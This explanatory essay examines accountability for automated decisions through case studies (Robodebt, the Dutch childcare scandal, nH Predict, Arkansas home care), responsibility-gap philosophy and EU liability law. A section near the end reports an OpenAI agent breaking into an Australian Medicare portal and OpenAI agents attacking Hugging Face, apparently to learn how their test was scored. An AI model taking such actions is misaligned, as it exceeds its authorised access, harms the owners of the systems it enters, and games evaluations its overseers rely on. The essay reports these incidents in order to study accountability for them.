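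There is good evidence that an audit can change what companies do. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested how accurately commercial systems judged the sex of people in photographs, and published the results in 2018, naming the makers as IBM, Microsoft and Face++. All three systems were least accurate for darker-skinned women. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini tested them again for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), their error rates for that group had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit hadn't covered, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for the same group. Nobody had measured those two earlier, so they may have been improving as well. Still, improvements as large as those at the three named companies, within about a year of publication, are unlikely to be a coincidence, though a faulty photograph classifier is easier to fix than an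 unfair hiring process.

No law required that audit, and its success owed little to the features lawmakers have favoured. The researchers chose the companies, needed no permission to test the products, ran the same photographs through each one, and checked them again later. Under Local Law 144, the employer decides whether the law applies, picks the auditor and posts the result. The Illinois audit law uses revenue to identify the companies it covers, and revenue is much harder to conceal than hiring software, but each developer will still choose its auditor.

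Official audits can change conduct too, if the body under review has to respond. New York's department agreed to most of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, but so far this is only a promise. A second review of the same companies would show whether the department has kept it.

Documents can also be useful long after filing, since a court may need an employer's audit and rejected applicants' scores to decide a claim. A law can instead regulate the result directly. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI in ways that discriminate and required them to give notice, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). An employer there can't defend a discriminatory tool by saying it posted the audit. But a rejected applicant still has to discover that the tool treated her unfairly, and to do so she may need the kind of figures that few employers in New York have published.

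## What happened when automated decisions in welfare and health care went wrong?

Regulators have barely begun to enforce the newest AI laws, so the best evidence on accountability comes from older failures. Governments and insurers have automated decisions about benefits and care for more than a decade. In Australia, the Netherlands and the United States, some of these systems harmed so many people that courts, parliaments or journalists investigated.

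### Robodebt: a simple rule that broke the law

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government ran an automated scheme to recover overpaid benefits, which became known as Robodebt. Payments to benefit recipients depended on what they earned each fortnight, but the tax office's records showed what they had earned over the whole year. According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by a government regulator, the scheme covered payments going back to 2010–11 and relied heavily on "income averaging":

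assumed income per fortnight = annual income / 26

Suppose a student earns nothing for half the year and claims a benefit, then stops claiming and takes a job at $2,000 a fortnight. She earns $26,000 that year, which averages to $1,000 a fortnight, including the fortnights when she had no job. If the benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $300, she was entitled to the full $500 while she was out of work. On the averaged income, she would have been entitled to only $150. The government therefore demands that she repay $350 for each of the 13 fortnights, or $4,550 in total, even though it had paid her correctly.

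Anyone can follow this calculation and see what is wrong with it. It involved no machine learning and is far easier to read than the three rules for Broward County. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found in 2023 that averaging, as the scheme used it, "neither produced accurate results" nor complied with the law on income. Recipients could disprove a debt with old payslips, but they had to find these themselves, sometimes from jobs they had left years before.

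The government had legal advice against the method before the scheme began. Law Society Journal recounts that the Department of Human Services outlined the scheme in June 2014 without identifying the law as an obstacle. In November 2014, lawyers advised a second department, Social Services, that averaging "did not accord with legislation". The commissioner found no evidence that anyone passed this advice on to Human Services at the time. Averaging continued until November 2019.

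Recipients could appeal. Community Legal Centres Australia points out in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* that the Administrative Appeals Tribunal rejected income averaging in numerous cases and that several oversight bodies held inquiries. But each tribunal decision helped only the person who had appealed. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at this first level, and the department didn't appeal its losses to the next level, where rulings would have been public. The Commonwealth Ombudsman criticised the scheme's unclear letters in 2017 but didn't settle whether averaging was lawful.

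When Madeleine Masterton, a welfare recipient, sued in 2019, the department recalculated her debt as zero, which left the court little to decide. That November, the Federal Court ruled that the debt of another recipient, Deanna Amato, was unlawful. The government announced the same month that it would stop raising debts based on averaged income alone, and the scheme ended in 2020.

The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000. Mothers told the commission about children who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices. In her preface, reposted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Commissioner Catherine Holmes described "dishonesty and collusion to prevent the Scheme's lack of legal foundation coming to light". A better explanation of how the debts were calculated would have done little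 to counter this concealment. Outsiders needed the legal advice, which officials had reasons to withhold.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal: a flag without a reason

The Dutch tax authorities, who also pay childcare benefit, used a model that was much harder to question. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a "risk classification model" that scored applications by how likely they were to be inaccurate. The scores ran from 0 to 1 and came into use in 2013, according to Eychenne's *In the Netherlands, a Discriminatory Algorithm has Impoverished Thousands of Families*. Dutch News' *Tax office algorithm led to racial profiling* (2021) reports that one of the model's inputs was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no".

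When the model flagged an applicant, a civil servant had to review the case by hand. The reviewer received no information about why the score was high, according to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021). She therefore couldn't check whether the reason was a good one and could only search the file for faults. A family's childcare paperwork could easily contain one, such as a missing signature or an unpaid contribution. The authorities read the law as letting them reclaim a whole year's benefit over a small fault, so even a flag raised for a bad reason could ruin a family.

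Eychenne reports that in 2014 the tax office summoned Leigh-Anne Jansen and her husband to prove that they had spent their benefit on childcare. After they sent the details, the office asked for more documents without specifying which, then stopped the benefit and demanded repayments of €7,000, €9,000 and €5,000 for different years. According to EDRi's *Amnesty International calls to ban discriminatory algorithms in its report Xenophobic Machines*, parents who tried to find out what they had done wrong got no answer, partly because the civil servants didn't know either. The GDPR's right to an explanation would have been hard for them to use, since these decisions weren't fully automated.

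The model also learned from experience, which Amnesty International says produced a "discriminatory loop". In an invented example of such a loop, two groups of 1,000 families each make mistakes in 5% of their applications. Officials check 400 families in one group and 100 in the other, so they find 20 mistakes in the first and 5 in the second. A model that learns from these totals, without allowing for the number of checks, will rate the first group as four times as risky and send still more of its members for review. Officials will then find more mistakes in that group, which will seem to confirm the higher rating.

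Telling the reviewers why each family was flagged might have helped, because a conscientious official, a judge or a newspaper could have objected to the reason "not a Dutch citizen". But it would not necessarily have prevented the scandal. Amnesty International's *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021) calls the model a small though important part of the affair. The harsh repayments came from the authorities' reading of the law. The Council of State, the highest administrative court, upheld that reading until October 2019, so a parent who knew exactly why she was flagged could still have lost her case.

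The scandal harmed tens of thousands of parents, though it is much less clear how many of them the model selected. The appeals system didn't stop it. Parents, lawyers, journalists and a few members of parliament pressed the matter until a parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. Accountability rarely leads to a heavier consequence, but this one came years too late for the families already harmed.

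### nH Predict: what is alleged and what is known

The American case is still in court, so most of its central claims remain allegations. It concerns Medicare Advantage, a program in which private insurers provide publicly funded health cover, mainly to people over 65. After a serious illness or injury, many patients need weeks of care in a nursing facility, and the insurer decides how much of that care to cover.

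UnitedHealth, the largest of these insurers, owns naviHealth, which developed a program called nH Predict. The program compares a patient with similar patients and estimates how much care she will need, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025). It draws on about six million past patients, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, in the newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered.

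The lawsuit's lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. According to the newsletter, UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance arm, covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) concedes that his records show the fractures, that appeals were filed on his behalf, and that the company didn't cover his care after the denial, but it disputes nearly every other important claim.

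| Question | The plaintiffs allege | UnitedHealth replies | Established so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided to deny care? | nH Predict, in place of doctors | Its physician medical directors | Nothing; the court has left the question for later |
| Could staff depart from the estimate? | Not without risking dismissal | Denies this | Nothing; the court has ordered the company to produce staff evaluation and pay records |
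| How often were denials wrong? | Over 90% of those appealed were reversed | Denies this of its own refusals to authorise care | No official finding about nH Predict itself |

The company has consistently said that software doesn't make the decisions. A naviHealth spokesman called the tool "a guide" in CBS News' *UnitedHealth uses faulty AI to deny elderly patients medically necessary coverage*, and the company's summary of its case in the *Amended Rule 26(f) Report* (2025) repeats that doctors decided. Even if this is true, automation bias could have led the doctors to follow the tool's estimates, and a company target may also have encouraged them to. The newsletter reports that naviHealth's internal documents set a target for 2023 of keeping stays within 1% of the projected days, which is less than five hours for a projected stay of 20 days. If the target applied to an average, staff who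 extended one patient's stay would have had to shorten someone else's to meet it.

### How few patients appeal

The "90% error rate" in many headlines is the alleged share of *appealed* denials that were reversed. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so we can't treat it as the error rate for all denials. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If both figures were right and applied to the same denials, appeals would correct fewer than two denials in every thousand.

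Better figures on appeals come from a federal watchdog's report of June 2026, the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*. It concerns requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities at 19 insurers in June 2024. As PALTmed's *OIG Report Finds Medicare Advantage Plans Overturned 95% Appealed SNF Admission Denials* (2026) summarises the findings, the insurers denied 12% of requests, patients or their providers appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of those. For every 10,000 requests, that gives:

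| | Number |
|---|---|
| Denied | 1,200 |
| Appealed | 216 |
| Reversed | about 205 |
| Denied and never appealed | 984 |

About 17% of the denials were wrong if none of the 984 unappealed cases had merit, and 95% were wrong if those cases were as strong as the appealed ones. The true share is probably between these figures, and some reversals may have followed new paperwork rather than an initial mistake. Either way, almost everyone whose denial was reviewed got the care, so the weak point was getting a review. A sick patient who needs a bed this week has to appeal, pay for the care or go without it.

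According to the newsletter, naviHealth's own reversal rate is 97%. That is worrying, but the figure covers admissions, while the lawsuit is mostly about how long insurers pay once a patient is in care. UnitedHealthcare called the watchdog's view "narrow and incomplete" and said, "We do not use AI for clinical denials" (InsuranceNewsNet's *Senators press UnitedHealthcare and other Medicare Advantage giants over payment denials*).

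*Refusal of Recovery*, an earlier staff report from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2024), linked nH Predict with a rise in denials. According to testimony before the North Dakota Legislature (2025), the report found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for all post-acute care rose from 8.7% to 22.7% between 2019 and 2022, and its rate for skilled nursing homes rose ninefold. The first figure is weaker evidence because it includes rehabilitation hospitals and long-term acute hospitals, and a company witness has sworn that naviHealth doesn't use nH Predict for those. The nursing-home figure is more relevant, but the timing alone can't show how much of the rise came from the program and how much from a decision to spend less. An insurer could try to deny a growing share of this expensive care with or without an algorithm, and the Subcommittee (2026) told UnitedHealthcare in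 a July 2026 letter that documents indicated insurers had sought ways to do so.

### What the court can find out

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims, mostly because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws behind them. The two surviving contract claims depend on the company's promise in its insurance documents that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" make the decisions. Without that promise, the plaintiffs might have had no case left.

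Patients normally have to finish Medicare's four-stage appeal process before they can sue, and none of these plaintiffs had. The judge let them proceed because they alleged that finishing was practically impossible. They say UnitedHealth issued a new denial whenever a patient won, and paid the few claims that neared the last stage so that none reached a court. At that stage of the lawsuit, the judge had to assume the allegations were true. They have not been proved, and the company denies them. If the plaintiffs are right, the tactic resembles the Australian government's handling of Masterton's debt, because conceding one person's case can protect a practice that affects everyone else.

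In March, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required UnitedHealth to produce documents on how nH Predict works, what it was meant to achieve, and how the company's internal AI Review Board oversaw it. But UnitedHealth may withhold the program's data, rules, source code and underlying medical guidelines, because Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins wasn't persuaded that they bear on the contract claims, which concern who made the decision. The evidence a forum can examine depends on the legal question before it, so the plaintiffs may learn whether doctors deferred to nH Predict's estimates but not whether the estimates were any good.

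Georgetown Law's tracker, which lists the main filings up to 18 September 2026, shows no ruling that decides the merits and none that lets the plaintiffs represent other patients. In May, the *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent other patients, and set 6 December 2027 as the approximate date for the case to be ready for trial. On 1 September, the court allowed UnitedHealth to amend its defence, moved one expert deadline to October, and asked the parties to propose other extensions (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026). It issued another scheduling order on 18 September, so the dates set in May may have changed.

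Nobody has established whether nH Predict harmed patients, or how many. UnitedHealth told the court that thousands of current and former employees had been involved in decisions to issue notices ending coverage, so the number of patients affected could be large. No court has ordered the company to stop using the program.

### Arkansas: when a court forced the answer

A lawsuit can achieve much more when lawyers get to examine the calculation, as a case in Arkansas shows. Through Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes, the state pays for carers to help disabled and older people at home. Until 2016, nurses visited each person and used their judgement to set the hours of care. The state then started using an algorithm to set them. A nurse still asked the questions, but the algorithm used about 60 of the answers to sort the person into a group, which determined their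 hours.

Colin Lecher reported in The Verge in 2018 that the algorithm had cut the help Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, received from 56 hours a week to 32. Neither she nor the nurse could see why. Kevin De Liban, a lawyer at Legal Aid of Arkansas, heard from clients that nurses blamed the computer. Small differences in the answers could reduce someone's help by dozens of hours a month. In one case, an assessor recorded no foot problems for a person because they were an amputee.

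Legal Aid sued in federal and state courts, and state officials and the algorithm's designer had to answer questions about how it worked. The lawsuits revealed that a software company had installed a version of the algorithm that did not properly account for diabetes. Another fault, in how the program handled cerebral palsy, produced the wrong hours for hundreds of people, usually too few. People found these faults only after a court gave them the right to compare what the program did with what it was supposed to do, since nobody could have found them from the letters announcing the cuts.

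In November 2017, in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against using the algorithm on the people who had sued. A lower court struck the system down in 2018. The state later adopted a method that calculates a person's care hours from the tasks she needs help with, such as bathing and dressing. A carer or lawyer can dispute that list one task at a time.

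Of the four cases, this one comes closest to the ideal, in which somebody with the power to act on the reasons for a decision learns what they are. But the correction was slow and depended on luck. Disabled people lived with reduced care while the cases went on, and they relied on free lawyers who were willing to learn how the algorithm worked. The state lost on procedure, because it had introduced the system without giving the public proper notice. If it had given notice, that argument for stopping the program would have been unavailable, even though the coding errors would have been the same. Fixing the errors would also not have settled whether the groups were fair, since a correctly coded version could still have cut Dobbs's hours.

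### Comparing the four cases

The table describes each system while it was in use.

| Case | Logic that people could follow | Faithful reasons given to those affected | Independent forum | Power to stop the system | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Yes | Partly; the method was simple but the letters were unclear | Yes: tribunal, ombudsman, courts | The tribunal could cancel only single debts; a court ruling led to the end | Disclosure of the legal advice, and an early ruling on the whole scheme |
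| Dutch childcare benefits | No | No | Yes, but the highest court backed the harsh repayments until 2019 | Parliament and government, which acted late | Reasons for the flags, and a forum willing to question the rules |
| nH Predict | In outline; the detailed rules are not public | Disputed | Yes: outside reviewers and courts | Reviewers can reverse only single denials; the court has not ruled | Appeals by most patients, and a finding on who decided |
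| Arkansas home care | Not by patients or nurses | No, until the lawsuits | Yes: courts | Yes, and a court used it | Testing and a usable explanation before the cuts |

Every row in the table has an independent forum, so having one clearly wasn't enough to prevent the harm. The most accessible forums handled one case at a time, so an organisation that expected to lose a few appeals could carry on as before. The forums that could stop a whole system were slower, and people needed lawyers, journalists or politicians to reach them.

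These four cases can't show how common such failures are, because they became famous only after they went badly wrong and somebody had the means to expose them. An agency that found a fault during testing and quietly fixed it would appear in no inquiry, even if it fixed the fault because it expected to be held accountable. The cases also can't show which missing element mattered most, since they also differ in country, law, money at stake and kind of software. Finding that out would require comparing many similar systems, including ones that worked.

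Although Robodebt is a single case, it disproves the claim that understandable reasoning is always enough. It is less clear whether it also counts against the claim that explanations and accountability together are enough. A defender of that claim can reply that the accountability wasn't real, because officials concealed the legal advice and the tribunal couldn't stop the scheme. That reply is fair, but it risks being circular, because no failure could count against the claim if accountability is considered real only when it succeeds. Anyone who makes the claim for a new system should therefore specify beforehand who can see the legal advice, who can suspend the system for everyone, and how quickly.

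## Who answers when many organisations, or an AI agent, caused the harm?

In the Robodebt and Arkansas cases, people at least knew which public body had to answer for the harm. This is harder to know when several organisations share the work. A hospital may run software that one company trained, another adapted and a third connected to its patient records. If the software harms someone, perhaps nobody will answer for it, even if every organisation involved has kept perfect records.

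Suppose three suppliers build a system to warn nurses when a patient is deteriorating. The model misses 4% of these patients, the data link loses the crucial test result for 3%, and the alert screen fails to show 4% of warnings. Each contract allows a failure rate of up to 5%. If the faults occur independently, the share of deteriorating patients whose nurses get a warning is

0.96 × 0.97 × 0.96 ≈ 0.894

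The system therefore misses about 106 in every 1,000 cases, more than twice the rate any contract allows. The paperwork would accurately explain each failure and also show that every supplier had done what it promised.

### Many hands

In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called this the problem of "many hands", one of four barriers to accountability in a society that depends on computers. The others are that developers dismiss faults as inevitable "bugs", that people blame the computer, and that software companies own their products but disclaim liability for them. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, argues that machine learning has strengthened all four barriers.

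Different groups may define the problem, choose the data, train many versions of a model, pick the best one and monitor it in use. Many AI systems start with a large company's general-purpose model. If the finished system treats one group of patients worse, the cause could be the original model, the data added later, or using the model for a job it didn't suit. Cooper and colleagues think engineers can trace such harms, though with difficulty. But they say making the model interpretable isn't enough to identify who is accountable. A faithful explanation might show that a patient's postcode lowered her priority without showing who decided to include postcodes.

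They also give the example of a skin-cancer detector that its developers expect to be right 94% of the time. If it meets that rate, the developers can describe any missed cancer as one of the expected errors. If it does worse, they can call the decline a bug instead of admitting, say, that they never tested it on similar patients. Some errors are unavoidable, for doctors as well as software. But a patient can't tell from her own case whether the error was unavoidable, because measuring an error rate takes many cases, which somebody else has to collect.

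### The responsibility gap

When many people contribute to a harm, those responsible may be hard to find. Matthias (2004) argues in *The responsibility gap* that sometimes no one is responsible. In his view, it is fair to hold someone responsible only if she had enough control, meaning she knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently. With an ordinary machine, people can tell from the manual who had control. The operator is responsible for what the machine does when it works as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible when it doesn't.

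A machine that keeps learning upsets this arrangement. One of Matthias's examples is a lift that adjusts itself to a building's traffic and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can say that the lift has changed its own settings since installation, and the building's owner can say that she used it as directed. The manufacturer also can't simply remove such errors, because the lift learns by trial and error. He thinks society can't realistically give up such machines, so it has to deal with the gap in responsibility.

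His medical example is software that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist. A pathologist could check every diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but if one were available, nobody would need the software.

Matthias infers too quickly that someone who can't predict a particular act lacks control over the risk. A dog's owner can't predict whom it will bite, but she can decide whether to let it loose in a playground. Matthias accepts that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without proper warnings, though he treats this as a separate matter. He also says that statistics about how often lifts perform well don't answer the question of responsibility. That may be true of blame for a particular failure, but the statistics give a company enough information to decide whether to sell the lift, what to warn buyers about and how much insurance to buy.

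### Blame for the nearest person

When responsibility for a harm is unclear, people usually still blame someone. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish examined accidents including the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the crash of an Air France airliner. She found that blame tended to shift away from the automated parts of a system, and from the people who exercised control through them, to the operators on the spot, who had limited knowledge and control. Her title refers to the crumple zone that protects a car's driver in a crash, except that a moral crumple zone protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator".

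MIT Technology Review reported the same pattern after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Headlines blamed Uber at first, but within days attention moved to the person in the driver's seat. Prosecutors later charged her and not the company. The blame had some basis, since her job was to watch the road and investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. But Uber had designed a job that depended on one person staying alert while the car mostly drove itself, and Skitka's simulator experiments suggest that people are poor at that kind of watching.

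A policy that requires a named official for every AI system can easily create a moral crumple zone. Suppose a benefits officer has one minute per case, sees no reasons for the software's scores and has to explain herself whenever she overrules one. Her signature makes her the easiest person to blame, although she controls very little. Before naming her, the agency should make sure she has the information, time and authority to reject the software's recommendations. If she doesn't, the person who set up her job should answer for the errors.

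### Is there really a gap?

Philosophers have replied to Matthias in several ways. In *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, Friedman distinguishes those who doubt that such gaps exist from those who accept them, some of whom aren't worried. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Daniel Tigard argues that our practices of holding people responsible are flexible enough to cover new technology. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher welcomes some gaps. If two patients need the last ventilator, any choice is terrible, and letting a machine choose could spare a doctor the lifelong burden of having made it. But somebody still has to decide which patients the machine will favour, and a bereaved family may reasonably want to question that person.

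The most detailed denial comes from Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, who thinks there is too much responsibility to go round. He starts with a lorry driver, borrowed from the philosopher Bernard Williams, who kills a child through no fault of his own. The driver doesn't deserve blame, but it would be appalling if he shrugged and said that the death had nothing to do with him. He owes the parents an answer, even if it is only that he took every care and failed. For Kiener, a person is answerable for a harm if she meets two conditions:

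- she caused it or contributed to it
- she already had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm

Neither condition requires fault, or an understanding of how the machine reached its decision. Kiener imagines a self-driving car whose software sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for clear conditions and speeds up. Its owner has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip less well in the wet. The car crashes, though neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused it to. The engineer and the owner both contributed, and both had a duty to guard against crashes, so both must answer. Whoever contributed more may have a stronger obligation to answer, but even a small contribution makes someone answerable. The same applies to the testers, regulators and executives who contributed.

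Kiener acknowledges that this creates a dilemma. Holding everyone to account isn't feasible, but singling out a few people would be arbitrary and unjust. He suggests that someone suitable could volunteer to take responsibility, which would make it fair to turn to her first.

Kiener is more convincing than Matthias about who owes an explanation. If a company builds and sells a machine that kills someone, it seems to owe the family at least an account of its precautions. But being answerable without being at fault doesn't establish who should pay or lose a licence, and few companies will volunteer when millions of euros are at stake. Whether the underlying problem is a gap in responsibility or an abundance of it, someone has to decide in advance who must answer, and the law can do that.

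### Liability without an explanation

Since 1985, European law has made manufacturers liable for defective products even if they weren't careless. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products marketed after 9 December 2026, explicitly includes software and AI systems. When courts decide whether a product is defective, they must consider any ability it has to keep learning after sale. A manufacturer also can't escape liability by arguing that the defect appeared after sale if it came from software or updates under the manufacturer's control.

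The directive deals with the problem of many hands by letting the injured person claim the full amount from any company that is liable for the damage. This largely avoids Kiener's dilemma, because the injured person doesn't have to pursue every liable company, and the company she picks can recover the other companies' shares from them.

She normally still has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. The directive helps her in several ways:

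- **Disclosure.** If she presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets.
- **Presumed defect.** The court presumes a defect if the company fails to disclose that evidence, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
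- **Presumed cause.** Once she has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect.
- **Excessive difficulty.** Sometimes proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, particularly because of technical complexity. If she shows that a defect or a causal link is at least likely, the court must presume it.

The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

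Suppose software recommends a dangerous dose of insulin and a patient falls into a coma. The company hands over its code and logs, but neither side's experts can work out why the model recommended that dose. If the patient had to prove the defect in the ordinary way, she might well lose. Under the directive, she could argue that a defect is likely because the software recommended far smaller doses for patients with nearly identical readings. She would not have to explain how the AI works to show that proof is difficult. The court could then presume a defect, and the company would have to prove that its product was sound.

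The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property, and the loss or corruption of data that isn't used professionally. It doesn't cover a wrongly stopped benefit or a discriminatory rejection, so people harmed in those ways still depend mainly on national law. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made some fault-based claims easier, including claims over discrimination. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Compensation also doesn't repair the software. If nobody finds out why it recommended the dose, the company may pay one patient without fixing the fault, which could then harm other patients.

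### The Medicare portal

An incident in Australia raised the question of who answers for an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself. In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and retrieved non-public files. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI's review found no evidence of access to patient records, and that the deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor".

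The table combines a timeline from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* with later reports. The timeline is based on documents released to parliament in November. Dates are in Australian time.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in UTC) | The agent accesses the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI records the incident after reviewing past agent runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible |
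| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident |
| Late September | The prime minister tells the public |
| 6 October | OpenAI answers questions at a parliamentary hearing |

OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice what its agent had done and at least 29 more to tell the agency. The news then took nine days to get from the inbox to the prime minister's office.

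The incident doesn't fit the idea of a responsibility gap, because one company, OpenAI, built and ran the agent and accepted that it had to answer for the breach. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, opened his evidence with an apology, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). He conceded that the breach should not have happened and that the company's response was "not good enough". He said OpenAI had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that, when asked why nobody had contacted ministers, he said staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to deal with their technical counterparts.

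His most important concession was that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI hadn't sent its email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Nobody can demand an answer for a breach they don't know about. Matthias had warned in 2004 that an agent acts beyond its creator's view, so the creator may not learn of a fault until much later.

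OpenAI had records of the agent's work all along, but they were among billions of runs, and records on that scale provide no accountability until somebody searches them. By October, OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to have AI models search about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents.

The search began after OpenAI's agents attacked the technology company Hugging Face in July. Hugging Face noticed the attack itself. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru criticised OpenAI for presenting what followed as a partnership (Combs, 2026, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the agents' records in August and concluded that they had attacked mainly to learn how their test was scored. The agents' written reasoning therefore helped investigators reconstruct the attack, though it hadn't prevented it,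 and such reasoning doesn't always reflect why an agent acted.

On 18 September, the government agency's security chief wrote that he would seek OpenAI's agreement to publish nothing without mutual consent, according to Information Age. There can be good security reasons for such a request. But a breach can also embarrass the organisation that suffered it, so the public can't rely on the victim to disclose it.

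Parliament provided most of what Bovens's definition requires. OpenAI had to explain itself, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to attend the hearing. Members questioned the company, and the committee's chair called the incident "utterly unacceptable". The consequences were less certain, as the government was still considering at the time of the hearing whether OpenAI had broken Australian law. Europe's new directive wouldn't have helped even if the portal had been in Europe, because nobody was injured and the files weren't private property.

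Some evidence suggests that the scrutiny changed OpenAI's conduct. Kwon said the company now monitors models in real time during training, and had told the New South Wales government about another incident within 48 hours. But one quick notice during a national scandal doesn't show that the company will be as prompt without public scrutiny.

Australia is considering mandatory reporting of such incidents, which OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic say they would welcome. Anthropic also says it searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar cases in Australia, but the public cannot verify this. A duty to report covers only what a company finds, so on its own it gives companies a reason not to look. The law would also have to require developers to keep and search their agents' records, and to let an independent party check the search.

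## Can an AI system earn trust without explaining itself?

Liability and reporting duties mostly apply after a system has failed. Medicine can also find out beforehand whether something works, by trying it on patients and comparing the results. Someone who trusts an AI system on that kind of evidence doesn't need an explanation of its reasoning.

### The reliability view

In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London defended trusting AI systems that can't explain themselves. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and they still prescribe lithium without knowing how it works. Convincing explanations, on the other hand, have led doctors to harm patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much breast tissue as possible would stop cancer from returning, until trials showed they were wrong. Another trial gave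 high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at risk of lung cancer. The researchers stopped it early because more of those people got cancer and died than in the comparison group.

London concludes that where knowledge of causes is incomplete, regulators should ask whether a system has proved accurate at a specific task, and should restrict it to that task. He disagrees with Rudin, who wants interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. London thinks a general preference for simpler models will lead to deaths whenever the simpler model is less accurate.

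Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, give the view a philosophical basis that they call computational reliabilism. A doctor is justified in believing a system's result if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. They draw on four kinds of evidence that a process is reliable:

- comparisons of its answers with known solutions and experimental data
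- tests of whether its results reflect the problem or are artefacts of the model
- its record of successes and failures in earlier use
- the judgement of experts

Durán and Jongsma also doubt that explanations can justify trust in a system. If a second program explains the first, someone has to show that the second program is right, and people usually can't follow that one either. This is a good argument against heat maps, but it doesn't apply to a model with three readable rules. They are also inconsistent about transparency. They say that trust doesn't require it, but later call it necessary but not sufficient for establishing reliability. The first position is easier to defend, since a trial can show that an opaque system works.

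Even a reliable result doesn't settle what a doctor should do. Suppose software correctly predicts that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One doctor gives antibiotics at once, and another waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Durán and Jongsma point out that both are putting safety first. The choice depends on how they weigh the risk of sepsis against the risk of side effects.

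### What a good average leaves out

If a system is right for 95% of patients, a patient still can't tell from that figure whether she is among the other 5%. Drug trials have the same limitation, and researchers partly overcome it by reporting results for different groups. But results for small groups don't mean much, and researchers can't report on groups they didn't think to record.

A model that is accurate on average can still mislead. One neural network predicted deaths from pneumonia better than its rivals, but it rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. This was true in the records, because doctors sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. If a hospital had used the predictions to decide whom to send home, patients with asthma could have died. London replies that the network was sound for predicting deaths under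 usual care and that nobody should have used it for anything else.

That reply is right, but it leaves out how researchers found the problem. They had also trained a readable model on the same data, and one of its rules was that asthma lowers the risk of death. That rule would have passed a test on past records. A trial on real patients might have exposed it, but only after doctors had sent some of them home. Reading a model can therefore be an easy way to find faults before a trial puts anyone at risk.

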